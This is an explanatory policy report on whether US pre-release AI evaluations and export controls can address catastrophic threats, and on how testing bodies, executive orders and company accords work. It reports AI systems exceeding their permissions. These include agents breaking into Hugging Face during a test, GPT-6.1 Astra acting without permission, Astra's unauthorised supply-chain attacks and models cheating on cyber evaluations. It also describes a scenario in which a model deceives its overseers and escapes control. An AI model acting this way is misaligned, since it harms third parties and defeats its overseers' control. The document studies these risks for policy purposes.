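# Can pre-deployment evaluations and export controls address catastrophic threats from highly capable AI?

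## What are the two tools, and which threats are they asked to stop?

The United States relies mainly on two national-security tools against the worst dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities before its developer releases it to outside users. An export control requires a government licence to send goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. In AI, the government has applied export controls mainly to advanced chips and, once in 2026, to the models themselves. Both tools concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Critics hold that several routes to catastrophe involve neither releasing a model nor sending anything across a border, so the two tools would not address part of the danger even if both were well run.

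### From training to release

A developer builds a frontier model with compute, the processing power of many thousands of specialised chips. In pre-training, usually the first stage, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text and other data well. Further training makes the model better at following instructions, writing software or working through long tasks. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, and whoever has them can run the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which examines how well the federal government could detect and handle an AI emergency, singles out weights for protection because a thief could in some cases use the full model for a tiny fraction of its training cost. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on servers they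 control and sell access to the model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development into three stages, with release last. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments that OpenAI now keeps away from the live internet. During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. During external deployment, it becomes available to people and organisations outside the company. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It tightened its rules after July 2026, when its agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

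A pre-deployment evaluation takes place when a model is about to move from internal to external deployment. Most are capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can, for instance, find software flaws or help to make a pathogen. An accurate result depends on elicitation, the effort (prompts, tools, extra training) that testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort the result by changing how the model behaves. Developers run many of these tests themselves, but private groups and two government bodies also take part. One government body is CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISSI in 2026. The other is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less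 sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), UK AISI and two private groups tested the model behind Anthropic's November release before it came out.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs the export controls on chips, which apply before training, when a buyer abroad seeks the hardware. A control on models applies after training, when weights or access would go to foreign users. An American company that trains and uses a model at home is ordinarily subject to neither control. Remote access complicates the chip controls, because a foreign firm can rent chips in another country's data centre over the internet without importing any.

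The argument for controlling hardware is old for this field. Larsen (2023), writing to the National AI Advisory Committee for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that chips are the hard-to-get ingredient and that nobody can in practice build a powerful system without them. He wanted export controls against countries that refused to cooperate on safety. He also wanted companies to need a licence before developing or deploying a frontier model inside the United States.

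### The threats

A catastrophic threat is a way AI could cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of mass death, the breakdown of essential services across a country or the overthrow of legitimate government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes a severe but recoverable disaster from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. Most of the evidence so far concerns recoverable disasters, and it does not show that AI could cause a permanent one.

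Six classes of threat recur in the debate. One is help with biological or chemical weapons. Someone who wants such a weapon often lacks the practical knowledge of a trained specialist, which a capable model could supply by answering questions. In one of three scenarios described by Wasil and colleagues, a company tests an open-weight model, finds dangerous biological abilities, and adds safeguards (refusals, filters or monitoring that limit what users can get a model to do) before publishing the weights. Within a few months somebody finds an inexpensive way around the safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. A real case had a milder outcome. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological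 weapons development", though that wording leaves open whether any of them wanted a weapon.

Large cyberattacks are another class of threat. Attackers prize zero-days, which are software flaws that the makers do not yet know about, and they need an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of a machine. Finding zero-days and writing exploits used to take scarce experts a long time. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said in November 2026 that its specialised model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It said 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Defenders can use the same ability, and OpenAI passed 304 critical findings to the people who maintain Linux, but attackers may exploit a flaw before it is fixed.

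A state could also steal the weights of a powerful model. In a scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, an American developer has halted work on its most capable system until it has adequate safeguards. A foreign power, probably with an insider's help, copies the weights and runs the system without those safeguards. It may then lose control of the system or use it against other countries. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), the company decided in late November to move the pre-training of its next model from November to January, partly to improve the protection of weights. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called the delay precautionary and said no incident had prompted it.

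A rival state that can train its own dangerous systems doesn't need to steal one. Wasil and colleagues imagine a model that does five to ten years of military research in one year. If a rival trained such a model on its own chips and gave it to its armed forces, no American tester would see it before use. Larsen wanted chip controls to slow such a project down.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intent in ways they cannot stop or reverse. The remaining scenario from Wasil and colleagues takes place entirely inside one company. The firm's earlier models made its AI research two to three times faster, and early estimates for the new model suggest ten times. Under competitive pressure, the firm uses the model internally even though tests show that it has dangerous abilities and may soon be able to deceive its overseers. Fewer and fewer researchers understand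 the experiments, the model helps design the security measures meant to contain it, and within days or months the people in charge can no longer control it. Wasil and colleagues call this specific takeover story quite unlikely on its own, but its starting point looks less remote than it did in 2024. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi cites an estimate by METR, a research group that tests frontier models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. That is close to the scenario's figure for the earlier models. Faster research is only one part of the scenario, however, and does not show that any model would resist its operators.

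The last class is misuse by a developer or a government, in which the model may work exactly as its owners wish. Wasil and colleagues imagine a company whose leaders use a controllable but overwhelmingly powerful system to seize power from the US government. They also describe a system that could take over nearly all the functions of the National Security Agency, and they treat it as something for the government to secure. But a government that wanted to escape legal and political checks could use that system against its own citizens, and would need far fewer cooperative officials to do so.

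### How close developers say their models are

The question became more pressing in September 2026, when two leading developers published results measured against their own danger thresholds. OpenAI grades models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules for dangerous capabilities. It rated earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is to devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out given only a general goal.

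In August OpenAI could not rule out that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that it had, the company's first such designation. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of the material, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed, high-severity flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The expert-led trials provide stronger evidence. In them, Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser. When the browser opened a single file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to raise an ordinary user's access to full control.

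A Critical rating describes what a model can do. How much danger remains once safeguards are in place is a separate judgement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release two days later, with the most advanced cyber functions limited to a smaller group. When OpenAI tried to talk Astra into breaking its rules on cyber requests, the model refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring have to catch the requests it doesn't refuse. OpenAI also said severe harm could come from malicious users or from unauthorised action by the model, and that the danger from unauthorised action exists during internal development as well as after release.

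Anthropic's finding concerns chemical and biological weapons and is more tentative. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic (2026), on its Transparency Hub, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help a person with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic changed the CB-2 wording from helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing to replacing world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification.

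Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards because Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models that it had placed at that level out of caution. For one of those models, Claude Mythos 5.1, it conceded that nobody could say with full confidence whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic did not place Opus 5.5 at CB-2 because expert testers found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misreported scientific papers after relying on their abstracts, and made errors that users without the right expertise missed.

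Outside readers have questioned how firm that line is. MCNAIR, reviewing the same decision for Mythos 5.1, pointed out that it depended on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. When Anthropic again placed a model, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2 in November, thezvi agreed but complained that the company had never made clear what score would have changed the decision. Developers can also change their thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting the framework that contains its Critical level, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of the same month lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. The developers' findings are good evidence that capabilities have risen a long way, but weaker evidence of how near a catastrophe is, because the company that sells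 the model also sets the thresholds and judges whether the model has reached them.

### The argument in premises

The critics' case can stand as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pre-deployment evaluations act when a developer releases a model, and export controls act when someone seeks to send chips, software or access across a border.
2. Some routes to catastrophe pass through neither checkpoint.
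3. Some of those routes are likely enough and harmful enough to justify the cost of measures that would work on them.
4. Therefore the United States needs further measures.

Wasil and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in 2024, before any developer had announced a Critical finding. They looked for gaps in detecting a threat, warning senior officials and responding. One gap was that, under the federal reporting rules of the time, a developer that noticed an alarming ability outside a formal safety test had no duty to tell the government. Their ten recommendations included regular interviews with developers' staff, emergency drills, stronger protection of weights and auditors placed inside the companies. These auditors were an early version of what people now call embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models.

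Their scenarios do not all support the argument in the same way. The runaway research system is never released or exported. The stolen weights cross a border, but a licence requirement stops only those who apply for a licence or fear the penalty for going without one. In the biological scenario, the company tests the model, finds the danger and publishes the model anyway. A government with the power to block the release might have prevented the harm, so this scenario supports a stronger evaluation regime more than a third kind of tool.

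The premise about where the tools act is an empirical claim about current law and practice, which lawmakers can change. A rule requiring tests before internal deployment, for example, would make evaluations apply earlier. The premise also understates the tools' indirect effects. A worrying test result can lead a developer to guard its weights better, and a chip shortage can slow a foreign project that American inspectors never see.

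The claim that some routes avoid both checkpoints is also empirical. Its weakest form is hard to deny, because companies do use unreleased models internally. The stronger form is that such a route ends in catastrophe, and the quality of the evidence for it varies greatly from one class of threat to the next. Testers have measured cyber capabilities directly, while a coup by an AI company has only been described in a scenario. Wasil and colleagues say they were looking for plausible threats rather than certain ones.

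The premise about likelihood and cost is only partly empirical, because it also depends on how much risk a society will accept and what it will give up to reduce that risk. A reader can accept the other two premises and still reject the conclusion by disputing this one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the difficulty an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

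## Who tests models before release, and what can they do about a bad result?

CAISI, a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is mainly responsible for the US government's unclassified testing of frontier models. It tests models by agreement with their developers. No federal law requires a company to submit a model for testing before release, or to change its plans if the testers find something alarming.

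### CAISI and its agreements

The Biden administration founded CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2024 the institute began chairing the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which brings in specialists that a small office could not employ. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists among its first members the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), ten Energy Department laboratories, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept the taskforce, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The office's newest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, uses President Trump's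 preferred term for AI.

Five developers have testing agreements with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the government had by then renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. These evaluations show that developers do cooperate, but the total doesn't indicate how often a result changed a model or delayed a release.

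Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none. When an ordinary version refuses a dangerous request, testers learn that the safeguard worked, but not what the model could do for someone who got around it. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where specialists from other agencies can use secret material.

CAISI has a modest budget for this work. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, gave a total of about $15 million by including this year's half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and described UK AISI's funding as almost six times larger. The two comparisons are roughly consistent,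 since both imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

CAISI has lost two directors since April. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer linked the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would serve as acting director. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

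The public also sees less of CAISI's work than before. It used to publish assessments of individual models, and NIST's website still has a summary of its April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause such reports while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish again. In the letter, which appears in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid models with serious security flaws.

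CAISI still publishes guidance on how to test models, but outsiders cannot read how the latest American models performed in tests. On 24 November, it requested comments on a draft document about measuring uplift, the extra help that a model gives a person beyond what they could manage without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft. The Associated Press's statement in November that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research" is therefore slightly too broad.

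Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the government had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing interference because they have no model reports to read.

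### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The executive order behind the pause in publishing dates from 2 June 2026, and it gave the leading role in one kind of testing to other agencies. Its text, printed in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process for models with advanced cyber capabilities:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
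2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model still under development passes the threshold. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

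The 30 days in the order's text come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The public might get the model later still. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could offer a week. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

The order contains no step at which a bad result stops a release. The section that creates the process also bars its use as authority for any mandatory licence or preclearance. A high score instead leads to early release to selected organisations, so that banks, hospitals and utilities can use the new model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the patches. This could reduce the harm from a model that will be released anyway,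 but it doesn't help the government if it wants a model not to be released at all.

The order requires the lead agencies to consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director. It does not name CAISI.

Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The director must consult other agencies, but they are not independent assessors either. Liu wants federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, to check the assessments, and she wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. She concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, points out that the order does not specify which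 factors determine whether a model is covered or how much of this the public will learn.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because developers could train their models on published test questions and attackers could learn which tasks a model does well. Neither reason applies to the rules of the process, which are also secret. The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News (2026) found on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished and that companies did not have to release results or even disclose that they took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief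 executive, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. Without such a statement from a developer, outsiders cannot tell whether the government saw a model before its release.

### Which dangers the tests cover

The bodies that test models, or have the power to, differ a good deal in what they look for:

| Body | Cyber | Biological and chemical | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yes | Yes | Guidance for developers, but no publicly known test |
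| NSA and partners, under the June order | Yes, classified | Outside the order | Outside the order |
| UK AISI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Commission | May evaluate | May evaluate | May evaluate |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CAISI's published mandate from NIST is to lead unclassified evaluations focused on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its chemical work is the most publicly visible. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to carry out a synthesis. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The TRAINS taskforce has a wider remit that includes nuclear and radiological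 security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, but its results are not public.

On 16 October, the American agencies CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for dealing with loss of control. They cover what the agencies call an "SI control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should give agents access only to the systems a task requires, watch closely any channel through which an agent could copy model weights, and prepare a way to shut the agent down. After an incident, they should resume training or testing only if senior leaders accept the remaining risk. The practices apply to models still in development, so they are one of the few federal measures aimed at the period before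 release. But they are voluntary, and the government cannot tell from a developer's compliance whether a particular model would evade its limits.

UK AISI tests for this danger more directly. Its *RepliBench* (2025) measures whether a model can carry out the separate tasks needed to copy itself to other computers, such as obtaining processing power and extracting its own weights. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models should assess loss of control alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

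No publicly known government test covers the danger that a company or state agency might use an obedient model to seize power. Capability evaluations are poorly suited to assessing this danger because the harm would depend on who gives the orders and who can refuse them. Tests of a model's hacking ability also don't measure how well its developer protects the weights from a foreign intelligence service. Classified work may cover some of this, but outsiders can't check.

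### Who can stop a release

CAISI cannot block a release. Transformer reported that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to it, and bills in Congress that would write its role into law have not passed. The wider government has more power. It delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and in June the Commerce Department used export-control law to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested one of them a few days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. But by Transformer's account, the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A bad result can therefore hold up an American model, but no published standard specifies which results would do so, and a model with equally worrying results might pass if its developer had more influence in the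 White House.

UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, and it relies on developers to give it access to unreleased models. It has influence through its work with other British agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and through its chief technology officer, who also advises the prime minister on AI. Developers also appear to use its findings. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. However, CAISI may also have reported flaws that the companies kept confidential.

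Of these bodies, only the European Commission has an explicit legal power to take a general-purpose model off the market because of the risk it poses. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Under Articles 92 and 93, the Commission can carry out its own evaluation, demand access to the model, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026.

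But a developer can release a model in Europe without the Commission's approval or an official test. A recall would do little about an open-weight model that people had already copied. The Commission's authority also covers only the European market, so an American company could keep a model out of Europe and sell it at home.

That leaves the developers, who can always decide not to release their own models. Their safety frameworks are meant to commit them in advance to withholding a model if tests show it is too dangerous, but a company can rewrite its own commitment. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The earlier version committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if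 it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change makes some sense, because if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models will come from the less careful ones, and the world may be no safer. But the exception applies when the race is close, which is also when a company has the most reason to cut corners, and Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is. Anthropic is still willing to slow down in some cases. In November it chose to postpone a training run, though no law required it to.

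In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), during the company's own tests the model sometimes did things it had no permission to do. Testing worked as its supporters hope it will, since the developer found a problem before release and gave up a product launch because of it. Other pressures may have contributed, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier.

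The case also shows how much depends on the developer. If OpenAI had chosen to release GPT-6.1 Astra, no American testing body would have had the authority to object. The government's benchmark under the June order measures cyber capability, and a model can get the same score whether or not it respects its operator's limits. Shelving the release kept the model from outside users, but OpenAI still had a working system internally.

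### The White House Accord

One day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among them. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding.

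Each company agreed to four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they act as their developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into systems unprompted. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it reveals. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator separately assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and must make sure that the company acts on them.

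On paper, this covers more than Executive Order 14409, which is about cyber capabilities and access shortly before release. The board committee may matter most, because a board has authority over a company's executives and could stop a launch. The auditor's position is weaker. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and, largely, how. The Associated Press pointed out that developers can also limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them. And the auditor judges whether the company's controls work, which is a narrower question than whether a given model is safe to release.

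The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies committed only to "aim to" have the board committee meet by that day to review compliance. A company that misses these deadlines will face embarrassment but no legal penalty. Separately, a federal task force that Trump announced in October is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would make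 its report due around the beginning of February.

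## What can a capability evaluation show, and what can it not?

A capability evaluation can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but is much worse at proving that it is unable to. Developers preparing a release and officials deciding whether to object usually want proof of inability, so much of the argument over test results is about how strongly a failed attempt shows that the model lacks the capability.

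### How testers build an evaluation

Testers begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm with an AI system and by what steps. An attacker who wants a company's secrets, for example, might scan its network, break into one computer, steal passwords from it and use them to reach better-protected machines. The threat model also limits what the tests can find. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that malicious people, or an AI system acting alone, could take a route that no tester considered.

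Testers then choose tasks to stand in for those steps. In cybersecurity, the simplest is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each challenge tests a narrow skill in isolation. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute moved beyond such challenges because they were unrealistic, too simple, and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use. UK AISI now also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end.

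To elicit a model's capabilities, testers give it instructions, software tools and a budget of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Like CAISI, UK AISI tests models whose safeguards the developers have reduced or switched off. This practice is risky because agents under test have taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In an international exercise on testing AI agents, AISI and its partners cited earlier findings that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

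Even when a program can check whether the model returned the right flag, a raw score can understate or overstate what the model can do. For AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, staff reviewed 6,390 transcripts, the records of what an agent did during a test. They found refusals and faulty tools, either of which can make a capable model look incapable. In July 2026 AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a pass may show only that the model found a loophole in the test. Someone has to check the transcript before a success counts as proof of the skill.

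A score is more informative when there is a human baseline to compare it with. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* rates each task in a set of narrow cyber challenges by how long an expert would need to complete it. The institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The comparison is rough because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

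The last step is a threshold, meaning a score or finding that triggers a safeguard, a delay or a warning, such as OpenAI's Critical level. Judging danger from a score requires a further argument, because the tasks are only a sample of what an attacker might try. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test. It will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real attackers aren't limited to those problems.

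### Ability and tendency

Most dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do when told to try. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do, including when nobody has asked for anything harmful. UK AISI has tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways. In cyber ranges, the testers gave it a target to attack. In separate simulations in September 2026, AISI looked for attacks that nobody had authorised. Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other organisations rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

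The two measurements matter for different threats. When a criminal or a hostile state misuses a model, a person supplies the intention, so the model's ability matters most. Loss of control requires both an ability to get around the operators and a tendency to do so. A very capable model that reliably stays within its limits would score high on a capability evaluation but pose little danger of loss of control.

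Barnett and Thiergart think a model's tendencies are harder to test than its capabilities. One method is the honeypot, a staged situation in which a model could do harm and apparently escape notice. A model that tries to do harm has shown a dangerous tendency. A model that doesn't may have recognised the test, or may behave differently outside it. They wrote in 2024 that the field lacked even a theoretical method for determining whether a system's tendencies were safe in general.

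### What success and failure prove

Barnett and Thiergart, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that these tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but cannot establish an upper limit. A model that fails a test might have passed with a better prompt, better tools or further training, and testers have no principled way to know when they have got the best out of it.

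Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. The model at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. The Naptime project then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The 5% score had therefore understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do by a factor of at least 14.

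Testers can also underestimate a model by stopping it too early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, argued that recent models' cyber abilities become visible only with large token budgets. In a later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, there were some narrow cyber tasks, around 8% of the institute's set, that models solved only with 10 million tokens or more. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Measured progress over the previous year was also about 60% faster at the larger budget.

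A fixed budget distorts results most on long tasks. UK AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A low cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these include serious attacks on organisations. METR (2026) suggests that testers simply report a model's score if it hardly changes as the budget grows, but use a measure that accounts for the budget if the score keeps rising.

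Barnett and Thiergart go slightly too far, however, in treating every failure as weak evidence. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, UK AISI found that every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. When scores have stopped rising and testers have tried hard, a failure is useful evidence that the model lacks the ability. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the test would reveal the ability nine times out of ten, a failure reduces that probability to about 9%. If the test would reveal it only three times out of ten, the probability falls only to about 41%.

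Nobody can directly measure how often a test would reveal a hidden ability. Testers can estimate it for familiar skills by giving the test to models they already know to be capable, but not for a kind of attack that no person or model has yet invented.

Testers have an easier standard to meet for misuse, because they only need to be better than attackers at bringing out the model's abilities. A tester who has a version without safeguards, and permission to retrain it, has an advantage over a criminal using the public version. The tester loses this advantage if the developer publishes the weights or a state steals them, and a foreign intelligence service may also have more money and better specialists than the testers. A model's failure on a test of dangerous abilities is therefore stronger evidence about what amateurs could do with a well-guarded model than about what attackers could do with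 an open-weight one.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

There is an element of chance in how models work, so one may fail a task on one run and complete it on the next. Suppose the true probability of success on each run is *p*. The probability that all of *n* runs fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any value of *p* that would make such a string of failures less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out is

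*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The formula gives 26% for 10 runs without a success, so ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds about once in every four attempts. A weaker but still dangerous model that succeeds once in ten attempts would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

More test runs lower the limit on how often an unwanted event could occur, but only slowly. If the event never occurs in 300 runs, its true rate could still be just under 1%. At 1%, a million uses would produce 10,000 events. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million runs without the event.

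These bounds matter most for a model's tendencies. One confirmed success shows that a model can break into a certain network, and the exact success rate then matters less. But a developer that wants to claim its model won't exceed its authority has to show that the rate at which it does so is very low, because customers may use the model millions of times. Repeated attempts also help attackers. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success.

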